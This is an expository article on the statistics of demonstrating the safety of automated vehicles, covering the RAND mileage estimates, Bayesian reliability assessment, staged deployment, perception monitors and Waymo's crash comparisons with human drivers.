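The figure of 275 million miles (about 440 million km) comes from *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 2.996 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives the number of miles that automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years. A larger fleet would finish sooner, but it would put thousands of cars on public roads before anyone had shown that they were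 safe enough.

The 275-million-mile figure assumes no deaths. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers have only a 5% chance of covering that distance without one. The chance rises to 22% if they are twice as safe and 74% if they are ten times as safe. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculate the mileage needed if deaths occur. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

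A lower confidence level reduces the required distance. According to Kalra and Paddock, the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, which would cut it from 275 million miles to 64 million. But a car no safer than the limit would then have an even chance of passing.

Requirements for perception alone can be just as demanding. The invented budget for pedestrian crossings allowed one collision in 200 million encounters, so a direct test would need 600 million encounters without a collision. At ten encounters an hour, that is 60 million hours of driving.

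### Adding what the engineers already know

The 3/n rule gives a carefully engineered car and a student project the same bound if they have the same failure-free record. Bayesian inference instead starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Choosing the prior is difficult because engineers rarely have evidence for a complete probability curve, and the curve's shape can largely determine the answer when the test produces no failures.

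*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid choosing a single prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% confident that the car meets its engineering target". The method then takes the lowest final confidence given by any prior compatible with that statement.

For a test without failures, the least favourable prior has only two points. With probability θ, the car's failure rate is exactly at the target ε, the worst rate that still meets it. With probability 1 − θ, the rate is just above the bound p that the team wants to claim, so the car is unsafe but as hard as possible to tell from a safe one. After n miles without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

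θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the main example, the target is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, but the claim is only that the car is no worse than they are. If prior confidence that the car meets the target is 90%, driving 69 million miles without a death raises confidence in the claim to 95%. A car at the target would cover that distance without a death 99% of the time, and a car just worse than human drivers would do so 47% of the time. After these probabilities are weighted by 90% and 10%, the first makes up 95% of their sum.

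| Prior confidence in the target | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

The method therefore needs less driving than the RAND calculation only if the assessor is already at least about 50% sure that the car meets the target. An assessor who was already 95% sure would need no driving, so the amount required depends heavily on the prior.

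Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods because it does not use machine learning. They would estimate the prior from how many similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. That approach is sensible, but there is no good estimate yet for learned perception. A backup brake also has to detect the obstacle, and if it needs a neural network to do so, the argument no longer holds. Before a car has driven on a road, it seems hard to justify today being 90% sure that it is 100 times safer than human drivers.

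If the prior specifies only how likely the failure rate is to meet a target ε, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the rate is below ε, and a claim just above ε requires a very long distance. With a target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, supporting a claim of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take 68 billion failure-free miles, compared with 25 billion under the 3/n rule.

The distance this method requires also rises sharply after a failure. By its formula for tests with failures, a single death raises the distance for matching human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, more than three times the 435 million in the first table. This happens because the least favourable prior now gives a safe car a death rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, the lowest that Zhao and colleagues consider possible, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not safe. If the minimum rate were 10⁻¹²,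 the required distance would be about 920 million miles, and no one can measure which minimum is right.

Testing is more feasible for machines with easier requirements, such as farm vehicles in a restricted area. Suppose the claim is at most one failure per 1,000 miles. If a team starts with 90% confidence that the vehicle meets a target ten times stricter, the failure-free test it needs falls from 3,000 miles to about 830. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* also describes the method as a way to make testing feasible when prior confidence is high. However, a team should not count the same test drives in both the prior and the data.

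### When the log doesn't say what kind of failure it was

Conservative Bayesian inference guarantees the lowest confidence only for the information the assessor supplies. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that this limit can matter a great deal when a log records failures without their type. Their example is a safety monitor that checks each of the car's planned actions and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can intervene unnecessarily (a false positive) or allow a dangerous action (a false negative). An object detector can fail in the same two ways, by reporting a phantom object or missing a real one.

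The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per classification. Until a failure occurs, it doesn't matter whether the log records failure types. After about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications, the assessor has 95% confidence in a bound less than 1% above the target. Then the monitor fails once, and confidence drops. The table shows how many more correct classifications it takes to return to 95%.

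| What the log records | What the assessor knows beforehand | Further correct classifications |
|---|---|---|
| That a failure occurred | A minimum for the total failure probability, or for each type | About 10¹⁰ |
| The type of failure | Each type has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10¹³ |
| The type of failure | Only the total has a minimum | Confidence never returns |

The more detailed log leaves less confidence because it records the type of failure. Suppose the failure was a false negative. If the log omits the type, the least favourable safe monitor fails at a rate of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the least favourable unsafe one at about 1.10 × 10⁻¹⁰, so one failure hardly distinguishes them. If the log records the type, the worst case is a safe monitor whose failures are nearly all false positives and which produces a false negative only once in 10¹⁵ classifications. The unsafe monitor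 produces one about 110,000 times as often, so the failure is strong evidence against the monitor being safe. Each later success restores very little confidence because the two total failure rates are so close.

If the assessor knows only that the total error rate has a minimum, the worst case is a safe monitor that never produces a false negative. A single false negative rules out this monitor permanently, however many successes follow. Knowing that both types of error occur at some minimum rate removes this problem. This assumption is fairly easy to defend in general, since real detectors produce both phantoms and misses, but the figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is much harder to support.

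The gap doesn't depend on a monitor as lopsided as this one. If the assessor knew that each type made up at least a tenth of all failures, the same reasoning would still require almost 3 × 10¹² further classifications. The gap depends more on how close the claim is to the target. A claim 100 times weaker than the target takes only 69 million correct classifications to support, and one failure adds about 1.5 billion whether or not its type is known, provided that each type has a minimum share of failures. The factor of 1,000 therefore doesn't apply to every claim based on poor logs, although the case in which confidence never returns occurs at any distance from the target.

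Salako and Muhammad call their targets illustrative, and did not derive them from the integrity levels in car safety standards or connect them to accident rates. At ten classifications a second, one car would take almost 3,000 years to reach 9 × 10¹¹ classifications. The study is more useful as a warning about a method than as a guide to how long to test.

If the log doesn't include whether each failure was a false positive or a false negative, an assessor can still be conservative by calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest result. For two failures, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, and one of each. Recording the type is better but takes work. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so the team has to simulate what would have happened without it. To do that,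 the team has to store the sensor inputs, driving conditions and software version with each decision.

### When a clean record lowers confidence

The calculations so far treat each mile or classification as an independent trial, but a storm can affect many miles in a row, and an unusual car can affect many frames. Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence can make Bayesian assessments "extremely optimistic". Their second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that once an assessor allows for dependence, a long run without failures can eventually reduce confidence.

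The model has two parameters, the overall probability of failure x and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. If λ = x, the trials are independent, and if λ is larger, failures come in clusters. If λ = 1, the system either fails every time or never fails, so the probability of n successes in a row is 1 − x, no matter how large n is.

Suppose an assessor wants to claim a failure rate of at most one in 10,000. The assessor is 75% sure that the system meets a target of one in 100,000 but gives a 1% probability to failures coming in clusters. The least favourable prior then consists of a 75% chance of a system exactly at the target, a 24% chance of an unsafe system with independent failures, and a 1% chance of an unsafe system with λ = 1. (The target and claim are those of Salako and Zhao, and the 1% is invented.)

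| Trials without a failure | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 50,000 | 98% |
| 300,000 | 79% |
| 500,000 | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

At first, the successes are evidence against the unsafe system with independent failures, so confidence rises. But a system exactly at the target should fail about ten times in a million trials, so it would be unlikely to produce a failure-free record of that length. The unsafe system that is stuck in its good state would easily produce one, so confidence then falls. Salako and Zhao mention two practical counterparts: the tests may have been too easy, or the method of detecting failures may have missed some. Salako and Muhammad obtained the same pattern in a model with two types of failure. Any doubt about independence eventually brought confidence to zero, though a smaller doubt took longer.

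The fall is steep partly because the assessor claimed to know so little. The least favourable prior gives no probability to systems better than the target, so an excellent record can only be grounds for suspicion. If the assessor could also justify a 10% chance that the failure rate is at most one in ten million, confidence after a million successes would still be about 90%. The fall disappears for software that might contain no faults. Salako and Zhao apply this exception to simple protection systems in nuclear power plants but not to automated cars, whose machine learning is imperfect.

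An assessor can therefore be more confident after seeing some failures than after seeing none. An isolated failure among many successes shows that the system doesn't always stay in one state, and that the people or software checking it can recognise a failure. Each failure still requires considerably more testing, and consecutive failures require even more. A team that doubts a failure-free log can insert known failures into the recordings and check whether its analysis finds them.

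### Counting smaller events

Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so a reliability claim about them needs fewer failure-free miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing that cars match the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, and showing that they match the rate of reported crashes takes 1.6 million miles without a crash. The fleet of 100 cars could drive either distance in about two months or less.

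To draw a conclusion about deaths from such a result, the team has to assume that the car's crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers. The United States had one death for every 174 reported crashes in 2013. By the 3/n rule, the team would need 522 crashes without a death to show that the automated car has no more deaths per crash. At the human crash rate, that takes 275 million miles, the same distance the team hoped to avoid driving. If the car crashes half as often, each crash can be twice as deadly without raising deaths per mile above the human rate, so 261 crashes are enough, but they take the same distance to collect. Counting minor crashes therefore saves driving only if the team has other evidence about deaths per crash.

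The best such evidence is probably the speed and angle of each recorded collision. An impact at 50 km/h does the same damage whether a person or a computer was driving, so a team can use these measurements to estimate the risk of death. This works much better than treating every crash alike, but it covers only the kinds of collision the car has already had. A detector that occasionally misses a trailer may cause a crash at full speed without any minor ones beforehand.

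Data on automatic emergency braking partly test whether severe crashes fall in proportion to all crashes. PARTS found that the system reduced all rear-end crashes by 49%, so a proportional forecast would be 51 severe crashes for every 100 without the system. The road data imply 58. The error is modest, but these cars still had human drivers, so the ratio of severe crashes to all crashes could change much more when software does all the driving.

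The comparison also needs to define a crash the same way for human drivers and automated fleets. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, but an estimated 382 when unreported crashes are included. An automated fleet that logs every bump and records 300 per 100 million miles would look worse than human drivers by the first figure and better by the second.

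Near misses are even more common. The best-known count is of disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the software or the software hands over control. Zhao and colleagues argue that the disengagement rate is not a measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over when nothing is wrong, and sometimes neither the driver nor the car notices a danger that passes by luck. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and pay less attention, so the count can fall even if they are overlooking more of the remaining dangers. If regulators judged companies by this number, they would give them a reason to discourage interventions. Near misses are still among the best ways to find faults, and a team should study each one closely, but estimating a death rate from them requires knowing the ratio of near misses to deaths, which hardly anyone has measured.

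### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Developers change their software long before a fleet could drive 275 million miles on it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, so the count of miles restarts with each update. With an update every three months, RAND's 100 cars would drive about 5.5 million miles on each version. Even if no one died in those miles, the upper bound on that version's death rate would be about 50 times the rate for human drivers.

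To reuse the earlier miles, the team has to assume that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the strength of this belief affects the distance the new version must drive. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. The table shows how far the new version must drive to support the same claim.

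| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one, the team can add the two versions' miles together. With 1% doubt, the team has to drive more than a quarter of the original distance again. At 80% certainty, the new version needs more driving than the old one did, because the assessor has replaced direct confidence in the engineering target with a weaker statement about how the versions compare. An assessor who has separate evidence that the new version meets the target should include it.

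A longer record for the old version reduces the distance required of the new version, but only up to a point. Once that record is extremely good, the worst case is that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not, so the required distance starts to rise again.

Developers usually support the claim that a new version is "no worse" with regression tests, which run it on situations that the old version handled correctly. Suppose a team replays 300,000 independent encounters and finds no new dangerous miss. By the 3/n rule, the team can rule out new misses that occur more than once in 100,000 encounters. With two encounters per km, that still allows a new miss every 50,000 km. If one in 100 of these misses were fatal, there would be a death every 5 million km, compared with about one every 150 million km for human drivers in 2013. Regression tests of this size can catch a bad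 update, but they cannot provide 99% confidence about the rate of fatal crashes.

The rest of the confidence has to come from the nature of the change. Being nearly certain about an update to the passenger display is reasonable if the display cannot affect the driving software. That certainty would be hard to defend for a retrained detector, because retraining may change its output anywhere. The calculation also applies when unchanged software moves to a new city, and the large drop in detection scores between Singapore and Boston is a good reason not to assume 99% there either.

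Improvement from version to version doesn't solve the problem. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted reliability-growth models, which extrapolate a falling failure rate, to 51 months of Waymo disengagements. They recommend the models as an aid to planning tests, but point out that the trend is of little use for safety decisions about the current version, because an average improvement over many updates doesn't mean that every update was an improvement. If the latest update made the car much more dangerous, the forecast wouldn't change until the next failure.

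## Releasing in stages and revising the claim

A team that updates its software every few months will never have driven far enough with the current version to prove that it is safe. Developers therefore release each version in stages, starting with little exposure and adding more as results come in. The team should decide before each stage which results would make it stop.

| Stage | Evidence it yields | What it hides | Reasons to stop |
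|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running beside the current driver | Perception errors and planned actions in ordinary traffic | What would follow from the new software's own actions | Misses that the old version did not make, or too much unnecessary braking |
| Operation with a human supervisor | How the vehicle behaves when its software controls it | The outcomes that supervisors prevent | Interventions that end in a crash when replayed in simulation |
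| Small driverless fleet in a reduced domain | Real outcomes | Rare failures and excluded conditions | A dangerous failure that the safety case had ruled out |
| Expansion | Enough distance to measure rarer kinds of harm | Local problems behind a good average | A city or condition with a worse rate than predicted |

### From silent running to driverless operation

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new software receives live sensor data but does not control the vehicle. Suppose it would brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there once every 1,000 km. A thousand ordinary cars driving 50 km a day would record about 50 such events a day, at no extra risk. But the test is open-loop, so if the software would have changed lanes and the driver did not, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the software would have faced. Teams also tend to examine the moments when the software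 and the driver disagree, so an object that both overlook may go unnoticed.

A supervised vehicle acts on its own perception, but the supervisor steps in before anyone knows how the situation would have ended. The *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) from Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, describes how operators take over whenever they think a situation might become unsafe, and how engineers can replay the intervention in simulation to see what the truck would have done. The accuracy of the result is limited by how realistically the simulation models other drivers.

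Without such replays, a supervised record can make software look much safer than it is. Suppose the software creates a dangerous situation every 10,000 km on average, and the supervisor prevents a crash in 99% of these situations. The vehicle then crashes once per million km on average, so a test of 500,000 km has a 61% chance of ending without a crash. Without a supervisor, the same software would crash about 50 times over that distance.

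The safety case also changes when the supervisor leaves. Aurora writes separate cases for supervised and driverless trucks. The supervised case relies partly on how the company hires and trains its operators and on how easily they can control the truck, and the driverless case can't use those claims.

A small driverless fleet is the first stage that produces real outcomes. Aurora limited its launch to a single route between Dallas and Houston and to sustained winds of at most 40 km/h, and planned to add bad weather later. Such limits reduce the risk, but a good record under them is weak evidence of how the vehicles would drive in a storm. Remote staff who help a vehicle can also hide a weakness in it, so the team should count every request for help.

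### Confidence bootstrapping

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) formalize this gradual approach mathematically in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. In what they call "confidence bootstrapping", a little confidence justifies a little operation, and if that goes well, the added confidence justifies more. At each stage the team makes a claim about a limited period, for example that the fleet has a 90% chance of causing no accident in the next year. This is much easier to support than a claim about the accident rate over the fleet's whole life.

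*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the same reasoning for airliners. Airbus A320s had already made more than 62 million flights, but tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights. Those tests, together with confidence in the development process, can support a claim about the first six months with a few aircraft. If those months are safe, they support a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet.

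Most of the early risk comes from doubt about the safety assessment. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which 90% of new airliner models have an accident in at most one flight in ten million, and the other 10%, the bad models, have one in every 100 flights on average. A passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that the model is a bad one. After 500 safe flights, the probability that the model is bad falls to 0.07% and the risk per flight to about one in 135,000.

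Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, so the team doesn't have to say how bad a bad system would be. Suppose a company is 90% sure that its driverless trucks are so safe that it can ignore the chance of a serious crash during the next few stages. It knows nothing about the other 10%, in which the trucks crash at some rate r. After n km without a crash, the chance of a crash in the next m km is

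0.1 × e^(−rn) × (1 − e^(−rm)) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−rn))

The company takes the highest value that any r can give. For a record of 100,000 km without a crash, this yields the following limits.

| Further distance | Highest chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 0.4% |
| 100,000 km | 2.6% |
| 200,000 km | 4.0% |
| 900,000 km | 7.1% |

The 2.6% corresponds to trucks that crash about every 140,000 km. Much worse trucks would probably have crashed already, and much better ones would rarely crash in the next 100,000 km. If the company accepts a 3% risk per stage, it can double the total distance each time, and ten doublings take it from 100,000 km to 100 million. But before the first driverless kilometre, the upper limit on the risk is 10% for any distance, however short. The company therefore first needs supervised driving to rule out very high crash rates.

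A larger fleet uses up the permitted distance sooner. If each truck drives 10,000 km a month, 10 trucks cover 100,000 km in a month, and 20 trucks cover it in about two weeks. Bishop and colleagues call the permitted amount of operation the "confidence horizon" and convert it into calendar time so that a company can plan how fast to add vehicles.

The calculation assumes that the trucks and their surroundings stay the same. This assumption fits a self-moving crane in a factory much better than a car sold to millions of people and updated every month. The calculation also depends heavily on the 90% figure. A single serious crash would make it almost certain that the trucks belong to the bad 10%, and the company would have to stop.

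### How Waymo and Aurora decide

Waymo (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready to deploy. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a proposal by Waymo staff (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), lists twelve criteria for approving a release. Waymo was still referring readers to the paper in June 2026.

Several criteria concern driving. Waymo compares the software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a reference, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired human, and its predicted collision rate with an adjusted human rate. It also checks how often the vehicle stops improperly or gets stranded, whether it obeys traffic rules, and how it behaves near pedestrians and cyclists. Other criteria cover the work behind the release, such as whether engineers have completed the hazard analyses and resolved known problems in time.

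At Waymo, the expert responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, so nobody can quietly relax them after seeing the results. The final judgement is still qualitative, and no criterion has formal priority over the others, though single events have blocked entire deployments.

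For each software release, the board also sets the permitted conditions, the pace of the rollout, the fleet's maximum mileage and each city's share of that mileage. The mileage cap limits harm even when the crash rate is uncertain. If the board can rule out only rates above one serious crash per 10 million km, a cap of one million km keeps the expected number of serious crashes to at most 0.1.

Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, although they refer to other publications on how Waymo sets some of them. They want industry and regulators to agree on the metrics first. That is a fair reason not to propose a common standard yet, but outsiders can't tell whether a company's review is strict or lenient without knowing its targets.

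Aurora has said that it will not start driverless operation until its safety case is closed. It put its readiness measure for the Dallas–Houston route at 97% at the end of October 2024. This figure measures how much of the safety argument is complete, and the last 3% could easily include the hardest claims. The case can be closed even if some tests fail, because Aurora's Safety Review Board can have the risk from a failed requirement fixed or reduced, or can accept it. In its account of the launch decision, Aurora refers to "an acceptable level of performance" but gives no figure.

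An outside audit can partly make up for this secrecy. In June 2026, Edge Case, a safety consultancy, announced that it had spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case and found it well structured and actively maintained. The consultancy examined the structure of the whole case but only a sample of the claims. If 2% of the claims were faulty, a random sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of including none of them. Aurora commissioned the audit, and its chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although the consultancy says he does not influence its reports. This audit is better than none, but a regulator should want one that the developer did not arrange.

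### Monitors that watch the vehicle

Both companies also rely on checks during operation. Aurora's trucks run continuous health checks, clean dirty sensors, and slow down or pull over if cleaning doesn't help. These checks find broken or dirty parts, but detecting when a network misreads a clean image takes a different kind of runtime monitor.

One kind looks for unfamiliar inputs by measuring how much an image differs from the training data. The filter in SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake, worked this way. It let through 2.9% of the false detections and rejected about 0.02% of the real pedestrians. However, the false detections were mostly simple shapes in a simulator. Such a filter also can't help when the network gets a familiar-looking object wrong.

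Another kind of monitor compares sensors. In Cao and colleagues' nuScenes results, the camera also missed a third of the objects within 10 m that the lidar missed, so a monitor that reacted to any disagreement would not have detected those misses. It would also have raised a false alarm for the 16% of objects that the lidar found correctly but the camera missed. Waiting for several frames of disagreement would reduce the false alarms but delay the response.

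A monitor can also try to predict danger directly. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) uses recent camera images to estimate the probability that a small racing car will stay on the track. Mao and colleagues calibrate these estimates, so that when the monitor gives a probability of 90%, the car should stay on the track about 90% of the time. Calibration can fail when conditions differ from the training data, so they adapt the monitor to new images to reduce this problem. In fog, for example, a neural-network monitor may become unreliable along with the detector it checks.

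*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a module that corrects the perception output instead of raising an alarm. The module works out which true positions could have produced the network's output, then gives the most dangerous one to the cruise control. In 45 simulated scenarios where the car had become unsafe without the module, the module kept it safe in 33 and failed in 12 (27%). The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average, which suggests that the interventions were mild. This figure doesn't measure false alarms, because it excludes drives that were safe without the module.

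Robot arms fail in other ways, such as behaving erratically or moving smoothly while doing the wrong thing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) combines two monitors that can detect these failures and need no examples of failure. One compares the robot's successive plans, since large changes from one moment to the next suggest erratic behavior. The other uses a model that understands images and text to judge whether the task is progressing. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues for separate checks on decisions and movements, because a collision filter can't detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous in a given context, and a language model is too slow to prevent a collision.

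False alarms are a serious problem when failures are rare. Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 tasks and fails at ten of them. A monitor that catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful tasks will correctly flag nine failures and raise about 50 false alarms. Staff would soon stop taking its alarms seriously. In a driverless car, each false alarm could mean an unnecessary stop in traffic.

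### How much credit a monitor earns

If perception makes a dangerous error every 10,000 km, a monitor that misses 27% of these errors extends the distance between unhandled errors to 37,000 km at best. A monitor that misses 1% would extend it to a million km. But to support the 1% figure under the 3/n rule, the team would need to see the monitor catch about 300 dangerous errors in a row, which would take about three million km.

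Artificial errors are quicker to collect than real ones, but the monitor may catch them more easily. If half of the real dangerous errors occur in fog and the monitor misses 60% of those, it misses about 30% overall, even if it misses only 1% in clear weather. The vehicle must also have time to respond to the alarm, and pulling over has its own risks.

Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging a monitor. Salako and Muhammad describe a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions in which a monitor intervenes wrongly twice and misses a danger twice, so it is right 99.992% of the time. But if only 20 of the 50,000 situations required an intervention, it misses 10% of them.

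Bishop and colleagues add that nobody can estimate a monitor's benefit separately from the vehicle it protects. A retrained detector may make fewer errors, but the remaining errors could be the ones the monitor never catches. The team therefore has to measure the monitor's miss rate again after retraining, even though the monitor has not changed.

### Checking the safety case in operation

Crashes are lagging indicators, which measure harm after it has happened. Teams also use leading indicators, which can warn them earlier. Aurora's example is hard braking. A single hard stop may be the right response, but a rising rate suggests that something has changed and prompts an investigation.

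The most useful indicators test a particular assumption in the safety case. The examples below use assumptions from earlier calculations.

| Assumption | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians cross only at the crossing | People who cross elsewhere, per 1,000 km |
| The car meets a stopped car every 500 m | Stopped cars per km |
| Tracking gaps are rare | Gaps longer than 0.5 s, per 1,000 km |
| The list of difficult conditions is nearly complete | New kinds of surprise, per 10,000 km |

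These indicators can show a problem long before anyone could measure a change in the death rate. Suppose the safety case allows one long tracking gap per 1,000 km and the fleet records 35 in 20,000 km instead of the expected 20. If the assumed rate were correct, a count that high would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The team should then restrict operation or revise the claim, even if nobody has been hurt. Waymo's criteria include a similar measure, the rate at which the company discovers new scenarios with a high potential for injury.

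A deliberate change also makes part of the safety case out of date.

| Change | What can usually stay | What the team must argue again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Hazards, exposure, braking distances | Miss rates in every condition, length of gaps, misses shared with other sensors, the monitor's miss rate |
| New sensor | Hazards, exposure | All of the above, plus test data, calibration and weather limits |
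| New city | Vehicle hardware, braking distances | Exposure, the mix of conditions, local traffic rules, miss rates on local streets |

Two cities can share the same written domain and still differ in risk. Favarò and colleagues give the example of rain that is within the permitted range in both cities but heavier or more frequent in one. Waymo can also hold extra reviews for a new set of sensors or a new vehicle model. Regulators may require further steps. After California's motor vehicle department approved a larger domain in November 2025, Waymo used *Advice Letter 0004* to ask a second state agency to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

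The old record still has some value after a change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer, in the same city and with the same software. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to 89.9%. They estimate that the winter record replaces about 120 summer scenarios.

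Even this modest benefit seems overstated. The figures are supposed to be worst cases, but a less favourable prior also satisfies all the stated conditions. It assigns 70% probability to a car that exactly meets its target in both seasons, and 10% each to one that is perfect in winter but unsafe in summer, one that is unsafe in both, and one that meets its target in summer but always fails in winter. Confidence then reaches only 84.7%. The 90% is also open to dispute, since summer may bring fewer difficult scenarios but more cyclists and children. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes, which are harder to justify, to future work.

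### Learning at whose risk

The best argument for releasing early is that some failures only appear in operation. Aurora gives the example of developers who had never considered that a truck might carry windmill blades. No simulation would include such a load until someone thought of it. A company that waits for proof from hundreds of millions of kilometres will also never start. And if the mature system would be much safer than human drivers, people will die during the delay in crashes it would have prevented.

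However, the people who bear the early risk are often not the people who benefit. A pedestrian beside a driverless taxi, for example, is exposed to its risk without having chosen to ride in it. In Strigini's airliner example, the risk falls to one in 135,000 only after 500 safe flights, and a new model has about a 10% chance of an accident before completing them. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly assessments before operation can go wrong. They argue that the stated risk of a new system should include the chance that its assessment is mistaken. A company that reports only its best estimate understates the risk it is asking the public to accept.

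Supporters can reply that nobody consents to sharing the road with learners or drunk drivers either. This reply holds only if the new vehicles add no more risk than the driving they replace. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, American drivers caused about one reported injury per 2.1 million km in 2013. If a company sees a 10% chance that its vehicles are unsafe, and almost no added risk otherwise, a pilot's expected injury rate is no higher than the human rate as long as unsafe vehicles would injure people at no more than ten times that rate, or one injury per 210,000 km. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, the company needs about 630,000 km of supervised driving in which no intervention leads to an injury when replayed.

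That amount of testing is realistic, and it seems reasonable to require it before the first driverless trip. It doesn't settle the question of consent, because a good average can hide greater danger to pedestrians. The company should therefore report results separately for people outside the vehicle and, before it begins, publish the conditions under which it will stop. If it isn't willing to stop when those conditions are met, it can't use what it hopes to learn to justify the risk to bystanders.

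## What deployed fleets have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This record of ordinary driving includes any crashes that only a machine would cause, which a replay of past human crashes leaves out. The record is long enough to show that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers are. It also shows that the cars handled several hazards badly.

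### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo compares its crash counts with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. It takes the human rates from police records and official traffic estimates for the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them or who was hurt. Per million miles, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury, while human drivers had 3.77. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21.

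| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
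| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation that treats the human benchmark as certain, so they cover only random variation in Waymo's own count.

The figure for serious injuries depends on three crashes. Waymo includes a crash in that row only if it has obtained a police report confirming the injury. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

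Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison, so it does not report them separately. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. Even with no deaths, the distance would be just short of their 275 million miles.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but anyone can download the counts and check them. The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles. More reassuringly, IIHS independently reached a similar result. It studied about 50 million driverless miles in four cities and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study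 finds*.

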